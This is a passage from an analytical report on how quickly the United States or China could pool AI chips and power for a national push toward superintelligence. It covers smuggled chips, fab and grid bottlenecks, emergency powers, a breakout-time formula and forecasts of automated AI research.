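Smuggling makes the method less reliable for China. Epoch AI therefore estimates smuggled chips in two ways, using evidence of how they leave legitimate supply chains and how dealers resell them inside China. The two estimates overlap, but their combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China.

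Estimates of China's share differ partly because they measure different things. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, because many of its chips are weak. An older Epoch AI count of chip clusters gave China 15 percent of the world's performance in May 2025. Even that may have been low. China reveals little about its computing infrastructure, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds. The sales database also tracks only one Chinese designer, Huawei, and omits Cambricon, another large chipmaker.

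The most relevant measure for a breakout is the performance of all the chips on a country's territory. For China, this includes smuggled chips, which Beijing could convert as easily as legal ones, but not compute Chinese companies rent abroad, because foreign governments could cut off access to it. The rough total of 2 million H100 equivalents, about 13 percent of the world's compute, comes closest to this measure, but given the uncertainty about smuggling alone, the true figure could be hundreds of thousands higher or lower.

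### What American and Chinese factories can make

TSMC's first fab in Arizona makes chips on a 4-nanometer process, which is suitable for Nvidia's H100 and its successor, Blackwell. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7 need a 3-nanometer process. TSMC plans five more fabs in Arizona as part of a $165 billion investment. Customers had booked all of the fourth fab's capacity before construction began.

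The Arizona fab does not yet give the United States an independent supply. TSMC plans to build packaging plants there too, but most American wafers still have to be sent across the Pacific to be made into usable chips, because packaging is concentrated in Taiwan. Memory also comes largely from Asia. Micron, though American, makes much of its memory there, and the two Korean companies produce mainly at home. In a crisis, the United States would have by far the largest stock of chips but would depend on Taiwan and South Korea to add to it.

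China has a much smaller supply but controls more of it. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), given to a US House committee, reports that Chinese companies had 41 percent of their home market for AI chips in 2025, with Huawei making about half of those sales. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of that market. For 2026, Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips.

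Each of those chips does much less than a leading Nvidia chip, so the numbers are less impressive than they look. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies compensate by linking many weaker chips into large systems, but these use more power for the same work.

Chan considers advanced manufacturing China's main near-term bottleneck. Export controls prevent Chinese fabs from buying EUV machines, so they use an older kind of lithography and print each fine layer in several passes. This produces more defective chips and raises the cost of each working one. Even so, the leading Chinese fabs aim to increase their output of advanced wafers fivefold within one to two years.

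More wafers won't help Huawei if it lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Without foreign HBM, its output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's compute by 2028, according to Epoch AI. This implies that China makes far too little HBM itself, although reliable public figures on its HBM production and advanced packaging are scarce.

Chan nonetheless thinks that the controls may speed up China's chip industry in the medium and long term by pushing the government and companies to build a complete domestic supply chain. Huawei could make more compute every year and its share could still fall, if Nvidia's output grew faster. China would then fall further behind in a race against the United States, but would become harder to stop by cutting off its imports.

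### Dashes of months and dashes of years

A domestic fab can contribute little to a dash that lasts only a few months. Wafers started after the decision take six to nine months to become working clusters, so any chips that arrive sooner were already in production or in storage. The fab matters more in a longer dash, because new chips then provide more of the total compute.

Suppose a state uses all its AI chips for the dash, and its installed compute grows by a factor of g each year. In T years it can perform (g^T − 1) / ln g units of calculation, where one unit is what its starting stock can do in a year. If chip deliveries stop on the first day, it can perform only T units. The table uses g = 2.5, the recent rate for new capacity worldwide.

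| Length of dash | Installed compute at the end, if deliveries continue (start = 1) | Calculations lost if deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 11% |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 21% |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 39% |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 65% |
| 3 years | 15.6 | 81% |

A state might use better algorithms to make up for losing a fifth of its compute, but losing two-thirds would be much harder to overcome, especially if a rival's compute kept growing.

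These percentages are an upper limit on what a domestic fab is worth, because it can replace only the chips it can make. If a war stopped production in Taiwan, the Arizona plant could supply a small fraction of what American companies now receive, and only if someone could package its wafers elsewhere. Chinese fabs would keep supplying Huawei, but Epoch AI modeled a shock to Taiwan and a wider decoupling of trade, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

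Fabs would matter even more in rebuilding after a long cutoff. AI chips generally last several years, though experts disagree about how many, and if a country could not replace them, its stock would shrink as they failed. A country that already had fabs, packaging plants and a source of memory could replace the failed chips and start expanding its stock again. A country with none of these would need two to four years to build its first fab, and would have to buy lithography machines or learn to make them. China is trying to make its own. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan expects it to be years away from commercial use.

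## Electric power and grid connections

New chips need electricity, and in the United States a large grid connection can take years longer to arrange than the chips take to make. If a dash depended on expansion, the wait for power could therefore determine the breakout time. Conversion avoids this wait because installed chips already have power.

### From chips to gigawatts

In Nvidia's GB200 systems, which many new data centers use, each AI chip can draw about 1.2 kilowatts (kW). The equipment around the chip more than doubles that. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server multiplies the power by 1.53, that switches and other computing equipment outside the server multiply it by a further 1.14, and that cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4:

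1.2 kW × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.9 kW

At peak, one chip therefore needs more than twice the power that an average American household uses.

Analysts usually describe a site by its IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not cooling. These chips use about 2.1 kW of IT power each. Since each chip does roughly 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, a site needs about 0.84 kW of IT power per H100 equivalent. The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites in late November 2026, with the last column calculated from the other two.

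| Site | IT power | Compute (H100 equivalents) | IT power per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX), Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 kW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic), Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI), Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
| Prometheus (Meta), Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 | 0.88 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft), Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 kW |

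New Carlisle is the exception because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips, which do less of this kind of calculation per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The page adds 20 percent to IT power for cooling and losses at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and 40 percent elsewhere, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. By that rule, Colossus 2 would need about 1.7 gigawatts (GW) at peak, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW of IT power in 2028.

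A million H100 equivalents of new chips thus need 1.0 to 1.2 GW in total. If the United States installs about 19 million in 2026, its share of the growth projected earlier, it will need about 20 to 23 GW of new supply that year. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reached a similar figure by tracking individual buildings. Their *US Grid Constraints* (2026) projects that American data centers will add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power at once. The chips themselves account for about 12 GW of that.

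More efficient chips slow the growth in demand for power but don't stop it. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. The difference between those rates matches the improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency, which has been roughly 40 percent a year.

### Waiting for the grid

A developer who wants grid power first applies to the local utility or the regional grid operator. Engineers study whether the existing lines and power plants can serve the new load, and what the utility would have to add. The utility then orders transformers and high-voltage breakers, builds a substation and sometimes strengthens lines far from the site. If the region is short of generating capacity, somebody also has to build a power plant, which needs its own study and grid connection.

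American regulators are trying to speed up grid connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, told six regional grid operators to justify or change their procedures for customers above 50 megawatts (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). One of the six is PJM, the largest US grid operator, whose territory runs from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In November it proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That review alone would take longer than turning a chip order into a working cluster.

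Power plants wait much longer. The American Public Power Association, summarizing data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports a median of well over three years in 2025 from a plant's request to a signed connection agreement. Waits have begun to shorten. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. Texas is the quickest region, with an average of 2.9 years for projects that reached construction in 2025, according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*.

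| Step in the United States | Recent waiting time |
|---|---|
| Study of a large new customer (PJM's proposal) | 1 year |
| Connection agreement for a power plant | More than 3 years |
| Gas turbines | 3 to 4 years |
| Transformers for a power plant | 3 to 4 years |
| Complete gas plant | At least 4 years |
| Power plant, from connection request to operation | 4.8 years |

Some of these waits overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total delay. The times for equipment and gas plants come from Ontiveros and colleagues, who note that turbines and transformers used to take about 18 months. They also find that utilities often miss their dates. A utility may promise a developer 500 megawatts for 2027, then postpone it to 2029 because the transformers or breakers won't arrive sooner. The utility usually pays no penalty.

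Permits and local opposition cause further delays. Since 2020, developers in PJM's territory have canceled about 24 GW of power plants that had signed connection agreements, largely because they couldn't get permits, equipment or financing. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites a count of at least 48 data center projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025.

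The American grid also has little spare capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues compare the dependable output of each region's power plants with its peak demand plus a required safety margin. They find almost nothing to spare in 2026 and a national shortfall by 2027. PJM's auction for 2027–28 secured a margin of 14.4 percent against a target of 20 percent, leaving PJM about 6.5 GW short.

### Power plants beside the data center

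Developers can avoid most of these waits by generating electricity on their own site, which the industry calls "behind the meter." *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI did this in Memphis, where gas turbines helped it bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Filling an order for chips takes longer than that. A 140-megawatt site could run about 120,000 H100 equivalents if its chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2.

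But the United States would need about 160 such sites for the chips it is likely to install in 2026, and their developers would compete for the same generators, gas pipelines and electricians. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes on-site plants as one of the more promising ways around the grid but says they still depend on limited supplies of gas and turbines. Ontiveros and colleagues are more optimistic. With large turbines scarce, developers have turned to fuel cells and piston engines from companies such as Bloom Energy and Wärtsilä, and this proved "far easier than many had feared." They expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

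AI companies have also made these plants cheaper by accepting more interruptions. Reliable on-site power is expensive mainly because it requires duplicate equipment, but training can resume from a saved copy of the model after a failure. Meta aims for only 99 percent uptime at many of its AI data centers, which have no backup generators. It has designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid.

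These differences explain why experts disagree about how severely electricity constrains American AI. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American compute. The magazine Works in Progress attributes the problem to the difficulty of connecting new data centers rather than to a shortage of energy. Ostrovsky, who writes for Epoch AI, thinks supply will probably keep up, because electricity costs little compared with chips and anyone who can afford the chips can pay extra for power. That argument is persuasive for a company with several years to build, but weaker for a government that wants tens of gigawatts within a year, because turbine factories can't immediately increase their output even if buyers pay more.

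Even with power available, the largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI. New chips delivered in the first year or two of a dash would therefore mostly go into buildings that companies had begun, and found power for, before the decision. Commercial projects under way, like wafers already in production, thus determine much of what a government could add quickly.

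### Converting chips that already have power

Converting servers from inference to training avoids the queue for grid connections, and it may add more training capacity than the number of chips suggests. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume in the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Berkeley Lab study, that servers used for training do 80 percent of the calculations they could do in a year. For inference they assume only 20 percent by 2030, because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle at other times. Under these assumptions, a server moved from inference to full-time training would do four times as many calculations.

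It would also use more electricity, though not four times as much. An idle AI server still draws about 20 percent of its rated power in the Berkeley Lab model. If u is the share of its capability in use, and a busy server draws its full rated power, its average draw is:

Average power = rated power × [u + 0.2 × (1 − u)]

This gives 36 percent of rated power for inference and 84 percent for training, so the server's power consumption would rise about 2.3-fold. Smith and colleagues caution that little measured data exists on how heavily inference servers are used, and they also model a utilization rate of 30 percent. In that case, the number of calculations would rise 2.7-fold and electricity use about 1.9-fold.

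Most sites could take the extra power through their existing connections. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers on average use about half of their grid connection, because operators want backup capacity and room for maintenance. The largest AI sites run closer to their limits. Epoch AI estimates that the 99 sites it tracks draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their combined 20.4 GW capacity, so running them all at full capacity would take at most 4 to 8 GW more. That is a small part of what the American grid supplies, but on a hot afternoon, grid operators in a region with no reserves might have to cut off other customers.

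A government could also replace old chips in data halls that already have power. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, replacing three-year-old chips could provide about 2.7 times as much compute on the same power supply. The government would not need a new substation, but it would still have to obtain the chips and provide suitable cooling and wiring for the new racks.

### Emergency powers

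The most relevant American law is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver electricity and to connect their systems temporarily in wartime, or when demand jumps or supply runs short. The Energy Department used it in 2025 to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closing date. Under the Defense Production Act, a national project could also take turbines and transformers that manufacturers had been making for other customers. Nobody has tested whether a rush to build superintelligence would count as an emergency under section 202(c) or as national defense under the Defense Production Act.

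Peacetime policy has been moving toward cutting off data centers first. A 2025 Texas law provides for cutting off large new customers when the grid is close to failure. PJM wanted to curtail large customers that had not arranged matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In a dash, the government would have to reverse these priorities and cut off factories or homes to keep the chips running.

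Officials might not often have to cut other customers' supply to keep data centers running. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could serve another 76 GW if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, by partly shutting down at times of peak demand. That is equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. The American grid is therefore short of generating capacity for only a small part of the year. If officials cut other customers' supply during those hours instead, the data centers could run without a break.

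Electricity diverted in this way can reach chips only through transformers and other grid equipment, and an emergency order can't supply transformers that haven't been built. These powers would therefore help most at data centers that are already connected to the grid, and at industrial sites with large connections that could be converted. Some bitcoin mines, for example, have already become AI data centers.

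The Chinese government could divert power more easily, because it owns the companies that run the country's grid. During a drought in August 2022, officials in Sichuan province ordered factories to close for days so that homes would have electricity. They could presumably close factories to supply data centers too.

### American and Chinese power

China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. It built 434 GW of wind and solar power in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large power plants and storage of all kinds, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. The figures aren't directly comparable, as the blog acknowledges. Wind and solar farms produce only a fraction of their rated capacity, and the Chinese total leaves out coal and nuclear plants. If the new Chinese farms average 15 percent of their rated capacity, they will produce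 about 65 GW, more than twice what all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need.

Much of the American total is solar power and batteries, which grid planners count at well below their full capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States is adding only about 15 GW a year of capacity that planners can count on at peak times, and that this must serve factories and homes as well as data centers. They expect less than 10 GW of new gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027.

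China also has more generating capacity in reserve. Its installed capacity is more than twice its record peak demand, although wind and solar plants can't always run when demand peaks. The technology analyst Rui Ma, who toured China's AI centers, said that people there "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025). A national program called Eastern Data, Western Computing moves data centers inland and away from the big cities, and Columbia Business School credits this shift with relieving the grid.

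It is less clear that China connects data centers faster. Ferguson thinks China does not lag in how quickly it can build them. But Brookings ranks the United States among the fastest countries at getting power to a new site, and American developers are installing on-site power plants faster than developers in most other major economies. Comparable data on waiting times in China are scarce.

Abundant power would help China most if it had more chips. The roughly 2 million H100 equivalents it had at the end of 2025 would need about 6 GW even if each drew 3 kW, a generous allowance for Huawei's less efficient hardware. That is less than a tenth of the expected average output of the wind and solar farms China built in 2025. China could therefore power many times the compute it has, and building more power plants would do almost nothing to shorten its breakout time.

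Pooling compute wouldn't close China's gap with the United States either. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China concentrates two-thirds of its compute in one national project while American companies keep theirs separate. It still projects that the leading American project would have 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute, compared with 10 percent for the Chinese one.

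Cheap electricity lets China get more from weak chips, since Huawei can link large numbers of them without worrying much about the power bill. It would also let China expand its computing capacity quickly if its chip supply improved, whether through domestic production, smuggling or looser export controls. An American push to build superintelligence could instead run short of power if it lasted more than a year, because chips could arrive faster than new sites could power them.

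### Spare power as a signal

If a rival found a site with far more power than its chips need, that alone would be weak evidence that the owner was preparing to expand in a hurry. The average data center has ordinary reasons for using only about half of its connection, and companies secure power years before they install the chips. Colossus 2, for instance, is due to grow from 1,246 to 1,531 megawatts of IT power in 2027. Filings with grid operators can also mislead, since only 13 percent of the power plant capacity that developers proposed to American operators between 2000 and 2020 had come online by the end of 2025.

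A data center's private power plant is weak evidence that its owner intends to build superintelligence quickly. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that developers of the largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 plan to generate all their own electricity, and according to the University of Houston, utilities increasingly ask big customers to bring their own supply. China's electricity surplus is also weak evidence of such intent, because it serves an entire industrial economy and would exist even if the government had no interest in building superintelligence quickly.

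Spare power is a better indicator of how soon computing capacity could expand. The owner of a finished data hall with a working grid connection but no chips can skip the slowest part of expansion. A rival could estimate how many chips the hall could support by dividing its unused IT power by about 0.84 kW per H100 equivalent. If a government paid to keep many such halls empty while companies waited years for power, that would be harder to explain commercially. Converting existing capacity to superintelligence development would instead raise power consumption at many sites at once, but so could a surge in ordinary demand for AI.

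## How long a dash might take

The length of a dash would depend on how much calculation the project needs, how much of the country's compute the government gives it, and how fast chips and methods improve during the dash. A short formula combining these factors shows which matter most, though some of its inputs are little better than guesses.

### A formula for breakout time

Suppose that on the first day the country's AI chips can together do K calculations a month, and the government assigns a share s of the chips to the project. The project needs R calculations in total, measured in effective compute, which accounts for better methods. If researchers find a way to get the same result with half the calculations, each later calculation counts double.

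Effective compute grows because companies install more chips and because methods improve. Call the combined growth rate g. (Here g is a monthly rate, whereas in the earlier table of chip deliveries it was a yearly multiple.) Anything that doubles every n months grows at a monthly rate of ln 2 / n, and the rates for hardware and software add up. After t months, the project does sK·e^(gt) units of effective work a month. The total by month T is:

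Work done = sK · (e^(gT) − 1) / g

The dash ends when this equals R, so:

T = ln(1 + gR / (sK)) / g

A hypothetical project would need 24 months of constant work from 10 percent of the country's compute. If the country's compute doubles every six months (a monthly rate of 0.116) and software efficiency triples every year (0.092), g is 0.207. Then gR/(sK) is 0.207 × 24, or 4.97, and T is ln(5.97) / 0.207, or 8.6 months. The table gives results for other assumptions. Its last row uses a more realistic hardware rate, the 2.5-fold yearly growth in new compute reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

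| Growth during the dash | Time with 10% of national compute | Time with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 4.8 months |
| Software efficiency triples yearly | 12.7 months | 4.0 months |
| The same, and compute doubles every 6 months | 8.6 months | 3.3 months |
| The same, and compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 9.6 months | 3.5 months |

With half of the country's compute, even rapid deliveries of new chips shorten the dash by only three weeks. Raising the share from 10 to 50 percent saves more than five months. In a short dash, computing capacity grows little and T is close to R/(sK), so five times the share cuts the time to not much more than a fifth. Growth matters more in a long dash, and it limits the saving from a fivefold increase in share to ln 5 / g, however large the project. At the rates in the last row, that limit is 9.6 months.

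### How much compute a government could take

The 10 percent in the example is close to what a leading developer already uses for research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and it split its compute that year about evenly between research and serving customers. The research half equaled roughly 8 percent of the 11 million or so in the United States. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI division together used about 6.1 million, equal to a little over half of the American total, though some of those chips are abroad. To reach 50 percent, a government would have to take roughly all the chips these five developers use, including those that serve customers.

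It could spare some of those customers by taking chips from other owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models, generated images and video, or selected the posts and advertisements people see. Around half of Meta's AI chips did this selection in mid-2025.

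This reserve may shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have two-fifths in about two and a half years and around four-fifths within five. Pooling would then add much less to what the leading projects already had.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated that pooling American compute would make the largest project four or five times bigger and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. It also calculated that a government project spending the same share of the economy as the Apollo program did at its peak, about $244 billion a year, could have 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. The largest American technology companies are now spending more than twice that budget in 2026, and on recent trends the country will have about 30 million H100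 equivalents by the end of the year. A national project would therefore contribute mainly by pooling that compute.

It is less clear how quickly officials could pool the chips. Berg and Ho point out that the US government invoked the Defense Production Act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. But ordering cloud companies to drop most of their customers would be a far bigger demand than ordering suppliers to prioritize medical supplies, and the cloud companies might well go to court.

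A delay in getting more compute would set the project back by less than the length of the delay if the project could begin with the compute it already had. For example, at the growth rates in the last row of the table, a project that works with 10 percent for three months and then gets 50 percent finishes after 5.0 months, compared with 3.5 months if it has 50 percent from the start.

Handing data centers over to a single project looks technically manageable. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents that xAI had built for its own models. One developer can also use very different hardware, as Anthropic does with chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, although a team that knew only one kind would need time to adapt its software. Merging the companies' researchers could be harder, because they use different tools and guard their methods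 from one another. A single project would also lose the benefit of several teams trying different approaches.

### Working across scattered sites

No single site has close to half of the country's compute. Colossus 2, the largest, has about 5 percent of the projected American total, so the project would have to use dozens of sites. Much of the work can be spread across them with little loss, including separate experiments and AI systems that write code or generate practice problems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

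The final training run is harder to spread across sites, because the chips must keep combining their adjustments to the model's weights, and slow connections between sites slow this down. Suppose the final run in the example takes a tenth of R. A site with 5 percent of the national compute would need 4.8 months for it at a constant speed, as long as the entire project would need with half of the national compute. A government in a hurry would probably have to link several large sites for the final run. Google has said that it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centers, so this can be done, at least where the owner has built fast connections in advance.

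The formula also assumes that more chips always shorten the work in proportion. Some steps have to follow others, so the formula's shortest results are the least believable. Berg and Ho mention the smaller trial runs that developers do before a very large one, and suggest that such steps partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed that a training run could last from two to nine months, so a dash of 3.5 months would leave time for only one short run. Developers also settle most of a run's methods before it starts, so an improvement found halfway through mainly helps the next run, but the formula counts it immediately.

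### How fast software improves

The example's threefold yearly gain in software efficiency comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell between 2012 and 2023. It covered pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They put the time for the compute requirement to halve at six to eight months.

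In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since raised his estimate of the gain to around 10-fold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds only about 1.6-fold when the training data and model size stay the same.

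The table puts these figures into the formula, with compute growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Time with 10% of national compute | Time with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 11.5 months | 3.8 months |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 9.6 months | 3.5 months |
| 10-fold | All training | 7.5 months | 3.1 months |
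| 60-fold | Matching a capability that already exists | 5.7 months | 2.6 months |

The disagreement is enormous, yet for a government with half of the country's compute it changes the result by only about five weeks.

The highest figure is also a poor estimate for a dash by the leader, because it describes catching up. Catching up is easier and cheaper because developers can train a model on the outputs of a better one, but this technique can't take them past the best model they have to copy. A country that is behind might improve at something like this rate until it reaches the frontier.

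The formula also assumes that hardware and software growth are independent, which may not be true. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested explained less than a 10-fold gain, and others in the literature explained less than another 10-fold.

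Much of the remainder came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the apparent improvement in software therefore came from using more chips. In a dash with no new hardware, software might improve more slowly than it has historically, although pooling existing chips would increase the scale. Ho thinks better training data explains another large part of the gain, and that part may depend less on scale.

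### When AI does the research

All these estimates describe progress when people do most of the research, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. According to Anthropic figures reported in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. The paper's lead author is Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI, and his co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

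One estimate is that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI systems matched experts and needed no more compute to run than today's. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day, and an AI system produces about 500,000 tokens when doing research that would take a person a day. A government that took over chips used for serving customers could use them to run automated researchers almost at once.

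Whether progress would then accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. If AI does all the research, the labor E that a fixed stock of chips can supply grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it increases as long as λ is greater than β.

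Estimates from three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of A would then take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nearly the recent pace, nine doublings would take 17 months and make software 512 times as efficient. At a constant pace, software would become about 14 times as efficient in the same time. But the data are limited, and for two of the three areas the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down.

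Even on these assumptions, automation would do little for a dash of three or four months, which would end before the first doubling. It could transform one that lasted a year or more. It could also shorten a later dash if companies had automated their research before the government decided to start.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more chips or people. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score by roughly 6.5 points. Historically, a given percentage increase in research effort has raised efficiency by about the same percentage. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent.

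They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent per point, because Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points, and 1.09^16 is about 4. They think the engineers' estimate is too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and the effect appears to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems had increased 100-fold in six months.

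### Do experiments need too much compute?

The main objection to a software-driven acceleration is that millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments. Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers there are.

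Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that compute and labor can readily replace each other.

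They then assumed instead that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model. Under that assumption, experiments have become more expensive, because models have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. The elasticity is then about zero, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem, because they enlarge the planned training runs by the same proportion as the experiments.

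The evidence, 27 observations, is too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second result, because it treats the number of large experiments a company could run as constant. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which called the findings inconclusive in a 2026 paper.

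People who expect compute to be a serious limit point out that small experiments can mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Chan and colleagues note, however, that developers already predict some results from very small experiments, and that automated researchers might learn to make better predictions or choose their experiments more carefully.

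Compute isn't the only possible limit. In a July 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that millions of workers could also be held back by the difficulty of dividing research among them and recombining the results. Newer theoretical work hasn't resolved the question of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, explicitly leaves bottlenecks in training and experiments out of its model.

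The dispute over whether experiments are the bottleneck affects who could carry out a successful dash. If they are, seizing commercial chips would both speed up training and allow more experiments, and countries with few chips would have little chance. If they aren't, a government with modest compute and a good automated researcher could make a lot of progress, perhaps at a few sites that a rival would struggle to find.

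Forecasts differ, as does the evidence. In an August 2025 study by the research organization METR, AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8 percent. Those figures predate most of the recent automation of research. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

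Chan and colleagues, including Clark, extrapolate recent trends to suggest that AI will complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Ho was more doubtful in February 2026. He expected progress to speed up but guessed that compute shortages would prevent the most extreme acceleration. He still gave roughly a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. None of these forecasts is about a government dash, and Clark's prediction could come true without the acceleration that METR asked about.

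### The unknown requirement

R is the least certain input, because nobody has a tested way to calculate how much compute superintelligence would require. Barnett and Scher list the time a country would need to reach a particular level of AI capability as an open research question.

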